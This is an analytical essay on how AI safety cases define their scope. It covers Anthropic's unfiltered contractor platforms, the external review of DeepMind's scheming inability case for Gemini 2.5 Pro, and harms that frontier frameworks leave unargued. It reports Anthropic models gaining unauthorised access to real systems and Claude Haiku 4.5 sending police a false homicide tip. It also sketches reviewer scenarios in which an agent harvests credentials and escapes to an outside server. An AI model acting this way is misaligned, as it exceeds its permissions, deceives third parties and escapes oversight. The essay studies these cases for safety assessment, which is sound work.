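Anthropic published its February report while the filters were off. The report was supposed to cover all the company's activities, but Anthropic now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The threat model described the attacker and the weapon, which would not have led an author to ask about contractors.

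A statement of operating context would have had to list everyone who could use the models. The contractor platforms were no secret. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* listed human annotation among Anthropic's sources of training data. Anyone listing the platforms as a channel would have had to state who vetted the users and which filters ran. The answer about vetting should have caused concern even if everyone believed the filters were on.

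The entry for filters might well have been wrong, though. A list can expose a channel nobody has considered, but somebody has to test each channel to find out whether a setting is disabling the filters there. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned commentary, recommends regularly sending the filters examples they should catch and treating a miss as a failure of the whole defence. Such a test would probably have revealed the contractor gap in May 2025, provided the testers knew the platforms existed.

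A list of channels can be incomplete too. Nobody would have listed the stolen key in advance, because the contractors created that route by exploiting a flaw. Entries can also be out of date or mistaken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in an outside evaluator's test environment and were supposed to have no internet connection, but the environment was misconfigured. A list that included this evaluator would still have described the environment incorrectly.

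Evaluators must remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do in the worst case, so testing an inability argument can itself create a route to harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave models internet access with their cyber safeguards off and ran one challenge 122 times. According to ai.rud.is, models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of those runs. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

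Other developers can also copy a model's abilities through an approved channel. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on Claude's answers, and the new model may acquire dangerous abilities while lacking Anthropic's filters. By mid-July 2026, Anthropic had applied its main defences against distillation only to Fable 5. It isn't clear whether a distilled model belongs on a list of channels, but the harm it could do matters to the safety case.

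So the reply is correct, and the argument needs a side-claim that the list is complete. That claim should be easier to support than the claim that a list of threats is complete, because no record exists of threats that nobody has thought of. By contrast, every request to a hosted model reaches a server that the developer or one of its partners controls, so the developer can compile a list from actual traffic and compare it with the channels its teams have declared. Anthropic's 2024 security plans already included automated scans to build an inventory of its software.

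Developers can also make omissions less dangerous by running the filters on every channel unless somebody approves an exemption. They would then need a complete list of exemptions, which should be shorter and easier to check than a list of every channel. A forgotten channel would still be filtered, even if it should have been exempt.

Anthropic's policy doesn't fully settle the matter. Version 3.4 took effect in July, about three months after the gap ended, and its recommended argument for known weapons covers only products and stolen weights. The policy mentions contractors only under automated research, where Anthropic asks developers to account for internal tools that are less restricted than products. A contractor platform could fit that description, but an author writing about known weapons wouldn't have to consider it.

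### Insiders outside the scope

A safeguard-dependent claim can also exclude certain attackers from its scope. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard sets out the measures that protect the weights of models beyond the weapons threshold. In the version of its policy that took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

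The footnote is about theft, but it also affects the claim about biological weapons. An employee who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers, so the claim has to assume no such theft occurs. Anthropic narrowed its protection against theft in the same month that it began to depend on these safeguards.

The policy's summary gives a different impression. Anthropic wrote there that it would assess whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal its weights. A skilled employee who steals them for money is a non-state attacker, so anyone who read only the summary would think the standard covered such an employee.

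The exclusion may have been realistic, because insiders need access to sensitive systems to do their jobs, which makes them hard to stop. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic again excludes sophisticated insiders, along with states that have advanced hacking tools, and acknowledges that no frontier developer can currently protect its weights against such attackers. Admitting this is better than promising protection that doesn't exist, but the exclusion should appear in the top-level claim, in words such as "unless a state or a sophisticated insider steals the weights", because it changes what a decision-maker is being asked to accept.

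The exclusion may also matter more over time. Anthropic expects stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation to make theft relatively more attractive. Mowshowitz thinks current security is already inadequate for Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

This exclusion doesn't cover the contractors, because they could reach an unfiltered model through their normal work, without theft or special skill.

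### Hosted access and released weights

A developer that hosts a model can choose different safeguards for different users and usually respond if those safeguards fail. Once it has released the weights, it can do neither. The table compares the main channels for biological misuse.

| Channel | Who can use the model | Safeguards the argument can count on | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
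| Public app or programming interface | Customers | Blocking classifiers and monitoring | Block requests and close accounts |
| Trusted access | Users the developer has approved | Vetting, with some filters removed | Withdraw the exemption |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms, May 2025 to April 2026 | About 50,000 people whom vendors had vetted | No blocking classifiers, and often weak vetting | Restore the filters and review stored conversations |
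| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone who receives a copy | None | No reliable way to withdraw the copies |
| Released weights | Anyone | None, because users can remove them | No reliable way to withdraw the copies |

The public channel provides the best evidence that safeguards can work. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The classifiers on the contractor platforms were still off during the first few months of that period. The blocked request is good evidence about the public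 channel but can't support claims about the others. Anthropic also can't count the misuse it failed to detect.

Even a hosted channel with no working filters has advantages over released weights. Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations because it had kept them, and it could turn the classifiers back on. OpenAI can do neither with downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so the developer of a released model has to argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, that it adds little to the danger from existing models, or that society can withstand the misuse.

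One company's release can also weaken another company's safeguards. In the opinion of ai.rud.is, GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic still restricts to invited users. If so, an attacker whom Anthropic turns away can get similar help from GLM-5.3, which has no enforceable restrictions. Anthropic might then be able to show that its safeguards work in all its channels, even though they prevent fewer attacks than its safety case suggests.

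## Does a threat-scoped claim answer the demand for a defined environment?

If a developer could show that a model can't cause a particular harm in any realistic setting, it would seem unnecessary for a safety engineer to ask where customers plan to use it. Similarly, we can agree that a torch powered by two AA batteries can't electrocute anyone without listing the rooms where people will use it.

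The argument is valid. Using the same symbols as before for the risk (R), its limit (t) and the realistic contexts (C), let c₀ be the context the developer intends. Then:

- R(m, c) ≤ t for every c in C
- c₀ is in C
- therefore R(m, c₀) ≤ t

If a model can't turn a novice into a capable attacker of power grids anywhere, it can't do so at RobotCorp, so describing c₀ adds nothing to the conclusion. For the specific harm it addresses, a worst-case claim also covers safety outside the defined context, the subject of the York argument's second branch, because it accounts for people who ignore the intended use or lie about it.

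An engineer can accept all this and still object that the torch may be unsafe to take into a petrol store, where a spark from the switch could ignite the vapour. A proof about electrocution doesn't cover that risk.

The premise that c₀ is in C also needs support. Knowing that the testers' worst case was at least as dangerous as the intended setting requires knowing what the model can use in the intended setting. This is fairly easy for biological weapons, since few customers would give a model more help with one than a tester posing as a well-equipped attacker. It is harder when the model itself causes the harm, because the most dangerous setting may be the developer's own offices, where the model can read source code and internal documents that no outside tester has seen.

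### DeepMind's blank deployment

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of the entailment argument because outsiders have examined its scope in detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for finding and resolving defeaters.

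Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the scope, drew their own model of the system, traced routes to harm and wrote counter-arguments, to try to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little involvement.

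DeepMind's top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". Y stands for the operating context, but DeepMind described it only as "internal deployment", which is ambiguous. It didn't specify which teams would use the model, for what work, or under what supervision. If the term covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, it included those who maintain products such as Android, which the reviewers say has 3.8 billion users.

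Limiting the claim to DeepMind wouldn't have settled the matter. If the security barriers between DeepMind and the rest of Google are weaker than those between Google and the internet, a model that only DeepMind uses may still have an easier route to those products than an outsider does.

The description of the system had just as little detail, so the reviewers drew up their own. It had 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts and stores memories, the language model, and the tools and monitors around it. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one of these components, the language model.

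The case did not define "severe harm" either. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It had excluded anything that happens regularly, such as a car crash, and left society to decide the threshold. The reviewers agreed that society had reached no consensus, but thought this made it more important for DeepMind to state which harms it was arguing about. They based their own threshold on New York's AI safety law and a British government scale for security risks.

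These criticisms assume that DeepMind used the case to decide whether to deploy the model, which the reviewers couldn't establish. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was research into a method, leaving "deployment Y" blank was reasonable, because others could fill it in. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision anyway. They also praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing frontier models, and wrote that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

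*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) offers some independent support for that last point. It lists what setting the scope and context should involve, including the intended application, operating conditions, system boundaries and downstream uses. It finds little guidance on how to draw boundaries around systems that combine parts from several suppliers, as frontier AI products often do.

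### Finding routes to a named harm

A defined environment may still reveal hazards when a threat-scoped claim has already named the harm, because the developer also has to find the routes by which that harm could happen. Test tasks stand in for those routes, so any route nobody thought of goes untested.

DeepMind described three routes: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers found more routes by asking what Google's employees might do with the model. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, but gives the agent a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials and sets itself up on an outside server.

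In another scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it. Under normal variations in load, the new settings cause a chain of failures in Google Cloud, which payment processors, airlines and hospitals rely on.

DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could hide what it was doing as well as the best humans and had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The reviewers rated these abilities as helpful but not necessary in both scenarios, because an employee's mistake gives the model the access it needs.

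The setting can also make up for an ability the model lacks. A model that couldn't work out how Google monitors it might find the answer in a prompt, in notes from earlier sessions or in a security document that an employee pastes in. A worst-case test therefore has to include whatever information the intended setting would supply, and testers can't know what that is unless someone has described the setting.

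DeepMind's top-level claim covers more than scheming, although much of its text is limited to scheming, which would exclude a configuration error. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes to severe harm. Narrowing it would be honest, but someone else would then have to argue that the cloud failure won't happen.

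The problem is smaller for weapons. Most of the work of making a biological weapon happens in the attacker's laboratory, so studying the developer's ordinary customers would reveal little about it. A threat-scoped claim therefore substitutes better for a defined environment when an outsider does the harm than when the model does it using access its users gave it.

### How many people are exposed

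If a model has no ability to cause a harm, the risk of that harm is zero however many people use the model. But tests can't establish that the risk is zero, and a small risk per user can add up across many users.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one employee's use of a model carries a 1 in 10 million chance per year of severe harm. The annual chance would be about 1 in 2,000 for a division of 5,000 people and about 1 in 55 for a company of 185,000. If each employee's use counts as a separate context and the limit for each is 1 in a million, the claim R(m, c) ≤ t is true for both the division and the company, though most people would want to know which of the two would use the model before approving it.

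Exposure also affects how much evidence a developer needs. The reviewers assessed how critical DeepMind's case was by the severity of the harm, the exposure to it and its controllability, as car makers do under the ISO 26262 standard. They found severity high and controllability uncertain. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, but they considered it substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, because DeepMind's work affects the rest of the world. In their view, this combination would trigger the most stringent requirements in the car or aviation industry.

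Those requirements are hard to meet with the kind of evidence inability arguments use. The reviewers write that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion. They know of no way to demonstrate this by testing a system's behaviour alone.

A developer that doesn't want to estimate exposure can assume the largest plausible number of users and set the limit on total risk. This is a natural choice for a public chatbot, and the claim then doesn't have to list uses. It also makes the claim harder to support, so a developer planning a small internal deployment would usually do better to define that deployment.

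### The premise about oversight

An inability argument should need few assumptions about the workplace, since the model is supposed to be harmless even with nobody watching. But DeepMind's argument relied on a large assumption, that people working under default oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that companies have stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them or taking them over, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few people to cause severe harm.

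One of the reviewers' first doubts was whether this was an inability argument or an argument that DeepMind could keep a capable model under control. It is partly an argument about control, so its conclusion depends on oversight. Because oversight is a property of the workplace rather than the model, the conclusion holds only in workplaces that have it. The developer therefore can't use the argument to claim that the model is safe in every realistic context.

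DeepMind therefore needed to describe the oversight. The reviewers wanted to know who would review the model's work, how quickly somebody could intervene and who could shut the model down. They also noted that employees may trust a model more than a colleague, and that a model may produce more work than anyone can check. Among other repairs, they suggested limiting the claim to an environment with specified oversight and treating the case as inapplicable wherever that oversight was missing. This would make the claim at least partly context-scoped.

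The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm, and their clearest example was the CrowdStrike outage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Wells (2024), in *CrowdStrike IT outage could cost UK economy up to £2.3bn*, reported that airlines cancelled thousands of flights and supermarkets couldn't take card payments. The estimated cost to the UK economy ranged from £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports the insurer Parametrix's estimate of losses at the largest American companies, a quarter of which had some disruption.

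Their other main example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm. The SEC (2013), which regulates American securities markets, found that Knight had moved a section of code in 2005 and broken a function that it didn't intend to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, so that certain orders triggered the broken function. When the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

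Nobody at either company needed exceptional stealth to cause the damage. If DeepMind's premise is about everything people do under ordinary oversight, the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample, because either estimate of the loss is well above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Knight's loss was less than half that threshold, so it isn't severe harm by the reviewers' definition, although it does show how quickly a mistake can become expensive.

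DeepMind could narrow its premise to the claim that oversight stops people who intend to cause severe harm. The two accidents can't refute this directly, because a saboteur has to find a weak point and avoid suspicion while using it. But if a careless change can get past the controls, a deliberate change that looks careless probably can too. Making sabotage look like a mistake takes some stealth, though probably not as much as the best humans have. So the accidents are good evidence that DeepMind set its threshold too high, but they don't show that a model with no stealth could cause severe harm on purpose.

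They are also good evidence for defining the environment. CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because its software had access to the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, on millions of machines. Kovrr's *the uk cost of the crowdstrike incident*, the source of the British estimate, traces this access partly to a 2009 agreement between Microsoft and the European Commission. A similar mistake in an ordinary program might have crashed only that program, and testing the engineers' abilities would not have revealed this difference.

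Knight's case shows that claiming to have oversight guarantees little. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised the firm for focusing on whether its existing controls worked as intended rather than on how its order system might malfunction. Even an accurate list of Knight's controls that morning might not have revealed the problem.

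### When the use or the model changes

A sound worst-case claim still holds when a model gets new users, which is a large practical advantage. RobotCorp's own assessment wouldn't apply if its accountants started using the model, but the developer's claim about attacks on power grids would. But a claim that depends on safeguards can fail when a new group gets access, as Anthropic's did when contractors used its models without the usual filters.

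Other changes can invalidate even an inability claim. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to name the events that would reopen its case, such as a model update, a sudden gain in capability, a change in where people use the model or new information about threats. They were particularly concerned about abilities that are both useful and dangerous. For example, the ability to infer what users believe makes a chatbot better at conversation but would also help it deceive them.

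When people start using the model in a new setting, the developer doesn't need to revisit a worst-case argument unless that setting gives the model something the testers didn't. To check this, the developer needs a record of what the testers provided, which is much shorter than a description of every use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers start their safety cases too late. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They find that work on frontier safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, which then counts as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Bird-strike tests are only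 one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

The comparison weakens inability arguments less than it seems to, because a model that can't help with a weapon is safe in that respect however its developer trained it. The model's history matters when the tests leave some doubt. For instance, a developer that removed the relevant material from the training data has a reason to expect the model to fail the tests, as well as evidence that it did. Such filtering has had mixed results, though, so a model's history is weaker evidence than an engine's.

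Feakins et al. also think that developers are relying on the reputation of safety cases in other industries without having earned it. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them. That is a good reason only if developers also adopt those industries' methods, including scoping the system and its context at the outset. This argument is sound, but the reputation rests mostly on practitioners' opinions.

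Feakins and colleagues also disagree with researchers at the AI Security Institute, who imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. This seems right for any model that is too capable for an inability argument to hold, because its safety then depends on what people do with it.

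### The York argument also leaves the context blank

Feakins and colleagues think that "threat model", as AI researchers use it, appears to be analogous to "hazardous event" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards. The match is loose, since a threat model often describes several events in sequence. But if the analogy is roughly right, developers who write threat models are already doing part of a hazard analysis. They usually omit the description of the system and its surroundings that should accompany it.

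Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a model with a badly specified goal, which safety engineers would call a hazard, becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. An engineer would normally record the hazard before assessing its severity, but a developer that starts with a severity threshold may never record it.

Their own worked example, however, looks a lot like a threat-scoped case. Its top goal, written in Goal Structuring Notation, is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in "{operational context}". The braces mark a blank for someone else to fill in, and a note suggests use in critical transport infrastructure or public release through a programming interface.

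Below that, the argument branches by hazardous event. One branch covers output that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The appendix explains the hazardous events and these stages but doesn't discuss the operating context.

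The two suggested contexts would need very different arguments. A model that helps run a railway might send two trains onto the same track through a simple error, which neither branch covers. One control in the weapons branch gives fine-tuning keys only to identified organisations, which makes sense for a public programming interface but has little to do with railway signals. In this notation, context is supposed to apply to everything below it, but replacing one context with the other here would not require changing any branch.

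Feakins and colleagues offer the example as an illustration. Their list of hazardous events ends with "etc", and they attach a separate claim about whether it is complete, so an author could add the trains. The example differs from frontier developers' practice mainly in its through-life controls. It leaves the context blank, much as DeepMind does with "deployment Y".

Barrett and colleagues specify the environment for RobotCorp. They want every case to describe the "system-in-context": what the case covers, what surrounds it, what is excluded and how the system may change while the claim lasts. RobotCorp's surroundings include the internet, its other corporate functions, the law and the person making the decision. They also include the Gemini 2.5 agent as its supplier delivers it, because RobotCorp vouches only for its own configured version. The developer's model is therefore part of the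 customer's environment, and RobotCorp has to rely on whatever the developer can establish about it.

### When a threat-scoped claim is enough

For the harm it names, a threat-scoped claim can replace a full description of the operating context if the developer can show that:

- no step in the argument depends on oversight, filters or limits on access;
- the testers gave the model at least as much help as the intended setting will, including tools, memory, inside information and other copies of itself;
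- the total risk stays acceptable at the largest plausible scale of use;
- the claim will lapse after specified changes to the model, its tools or the world outside.

The developer still has to know something about the intended setting to compare it with the tests and to choose the scale. But it needs only upper limits on what the model will be able to access and how many people will use it. A developer could state these limits for a public chatbot, even though it couldn't list the chatbot's uses.

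OpenAI's inability claim about gpt-oss meets the condition about oversight because it covers copies that OpenAI can't control. It does less well on the other conditions because the testers used simple scaffolding, the risk threshold is private, and there is no way to recall the model.

DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on oversight, so it doesn't qualify as it stands. DeepMind could drop that premise and try to show that the model couldn't cause severe harm even without supervision. Or it could keep the premise and specify the offices, employees and supervision it assumes.

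## Harms that threat-scoped cases leave unargued

A developer that meets all four conditions has still argued only about the harm it named. The model could cause many others, and for each one the developer has either argued in the safety case that the risk is acceptable, expressly excluded the harm, or never mentioned it.

### Why silence can look like approval

Without an argument, there is no reason to think that a risk is low, and most developers argue about very few risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the developers monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and most don't explain why they left out the rest. Only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and the technology company G42) scored above 10% for explaining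 their exclusions. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, had helped to write G42's framework.

Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, does state some exclusions. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considers studies of these dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Weak research isn't evidence that the danger is small, though it may be a good reason to wait for better studies. A reader of Cohere's framework at least knows that Cohere hasn't made a safety argument about these harms. When a developer doesn't mention a harm, the reader can't tell whether the developer judged it minor, left it to another team, or never thought of it.

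When a safety case excludes a harm or doesn't mention it, readers can easily mistake this for approval, because developers tend to state their conclusions in general terms. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels poses "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". Google's reason is that such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. The conclusion therefore applies only to those scenarios, and Google writes elsewhere in the framework that its other safety practices address other risks. Someone who reads only the conclusion could think it covers every risk the model poses.

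The decision to release a model also covers more than the argument does. The argument may address only biological weapons, but a company that releases the model has in effect accepted every risk the model poses, including those the company never assessed.

### What the frameworks argue about

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table compares these subdomains with the threats in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks to show what is missing. A subdomain counts as argued if at least one of the three developers addresses its most severe cases.

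| Domain | Argued about | Argued about in part | Not argued about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | None | None | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | None | Attacks on AI systems, mainly theft of a model's weights | Leaks of personal information |
| Misinformation | None | None | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
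| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm | Disinformation and influence at scale; fraud and targeted manipulation | None |
| Human-computer interaction | None | None | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | None | Concentration of power | Inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
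| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | None | Lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 17 |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The two partial entries under misuse are there because Google, alone among the three, lists harmful manipulation. Concentration of power gets a partial entry because Anthropic worries that automated research could upset the global balance of power. Including Meta in the table would strengthen the entry for fraud, since its framework lists widespread economic damage from scams as a catastrophic outcome.

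The proportion of subdomains left unargued, 17 of 24, doesn't measure the proportion of danger left unargued. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and just one of the subdomains that developers do address includes biological weapons. A developer also couldn't reasonably argue about every subdomain in a safety case for one model. Governance failure, for example, is mostly a problem for governments. Even the taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, which were written to classify risks, covered only eight of the 24 subdomains on average.

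Most of the subdomains that developers argue about involve people or models doing harm on purpose. Developers make no argument about lack of capability or robustness, the subdomain for AI that doesn't work well enough, although an engineer assessing almost any other product would start there.

### Five ways a harm goes unargued

A harm may fall below the severity threshold. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also argue that OpenAI made the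 chatbot agreeable to build trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states have not yet proved these allegations.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe the typical teenager, but they are weak evidence about the few who are most at risk.

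OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. No single user's case could come close to that, even if every allegation in it were true, but the total across all users might. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to one death a year for every 100,000 of them, or 5,000 deaths a year. California's SB 53 wouldn't count those deaths together, because its threshold applies to a single incident, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would.

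The suits also go beyond everyday harms. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving models unless they can be shown to align with human values. OpenAI already tracks self-improvement as a threat, so the states are asking for a stronger argument on that point. Their complaint about medical advice, by contrast, concerns a harm for which the framework requires no argument.

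A model can make harmful errors in ordinary use without an attacker and without scheming. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It was told not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer.

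The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the police form very well, because no restriction blocked the model. Somebody could have found this hazard in advance by asking what kinds of website a random selection would include, which is a question about operating context.

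Harm can also come from a combination of causes that a developer assesses separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from a misconfigured test environment that their instructions described as a simulation. Anthropic attributes this to a failure of operational security combined with two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone assessing the models might assume that the test environment is sealed, while someone assessing the environment might assume that a model would stop once it noticed a real target. If both assumptions were wrong, harm could occur even though each assessment had looked sound.

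Harm that accumulates slowly is even harder to assign to one safety case. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives the example of social media recommender systems, which are technically sound, in that they keep users engaged as designed, but also amplify polarisation and misinformation. The paper gives no figures for this effect. No single recommendation does noticeable harm, so there is no event to describe in a threat model. Harm can also build up across many systems. If most investment firms relied on one model for their research, its biases could move a whole market, even if each firm had checked that its own use was safe.

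That example comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies domain-specific harms. The researchers, from the financial data company Bloomberg, listed risks based on the rules that govern investment firms. They then had red teams write dangerous requests and tested whether publicly available filters caught them. The filters missed most of the risks on the list, which isn't surprising because their developers had built them for general problems such as toxicity. The study doesn't show that any client lost money, but it does show that a good result on a general safety test is weak evidence that a system is safe to use at a brokerage.

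Threat-scoped cases leave some harms unargued partly because the same answer can be acceptable in one setting and a breach of duty in another. Under a general-purpose benchmark that Gehrmann and colleagues discuss, a model may give financial advice if it adds a disclaimer. But an American investment adviser must always serve the client's best interest, and a disclaimer may not satisfy that duty. Terren describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, because it had learned from biased hiring decisions. A developer's list of catastrophic threats would not lead anyone to look for this bias, but an assessor who knew the tool's purpose would probably check for it first.

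### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind's researchers have explained more fully than most why they leave some of these harms aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks into four areas according to who or what is at fault. The areas can overlap and aren't meant to be exhaustive. Google's framework covers them unevenly.

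| Risk area | How the harm arises | Coverage in Google's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm, against the developer's wishes | Weapons, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | Specific scenarios that could lead to significant or severe harm |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | None |
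| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Only where automated AI research could make such risks worse |

In their research paper, Shah and colleagues expressly exclude mistakes and structural risks from their plan. Google's framework, the policy that governs releases, omits mistakes without comment, so only someone who reads both documents would know that the omission was deliberate.

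A harm can also fall within a listed area and still go unargued. Shah and colleagues define a model's knowledge broadly enough that misalignment includes bias against minority groups and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. By this definition, the hiring tool was misaligned, and so was ChatGPT if the states are right about its agreeableness. Google's framework covers misalignment only in scenarios with much larger consequences. The police tip is harder to classify. It was misalignment if something inside Claude registered that it had seen nobody, and a mistake otherwise, though the police would have had the same false lead either way.

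The argument for excluding mistakes is that they are unlikely to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues reason that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely rare, and that it should work about as well for errors by AI. They also expect defences against hostile people to stop accidents. The police tip supports this expectation, since a website that anyone can write to needs some way to set aside junk, and the false tip was set aside with the rest. But no such defence protects a person who is alone when they ask a chatbot about a dose of medicine.

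Shah and colleagues concede that severe harm from human error is rare partly because they set a high bar for "severe", and the CrowdStrike outage suggests that an error can cause harm that would count as severe under a lower bar. They consider severe harm from AI mistakes most plausible in scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and in military use, where competition may push people to deploy systems too early.

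Structural risks are left out for a different reason. These harms often need new laws or institutions, each may need its own remedy, and a developer can do little about them alone. That is a fair reason to keep them out of a technical plan, but it doesn't show that they are small.

### Why worst-case tests don't reach errors

Developers can test for misuse, such as help with weapons, in the worst case, which is a setting where the model is very capable. The same test doesn't work for mistakes, because they may do the most harm where the model is weak and people trust it without checking its output.

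A rough formula for the risk from errors in a context c is:

R(m, c) = n(c) × e(m, c) × u(c) × s(c)

Here n is the number of answers or actions per year, e is the share that contain a harmful error, u is the share of those errors that nobody catches, and s is the average harm from an uncaught error. The terms n, u and s describe the setting rather than the model. The error rate e depends on both, and it will usually be lower in a worst-case misuse test because testers give the model good tools and extra computing power.

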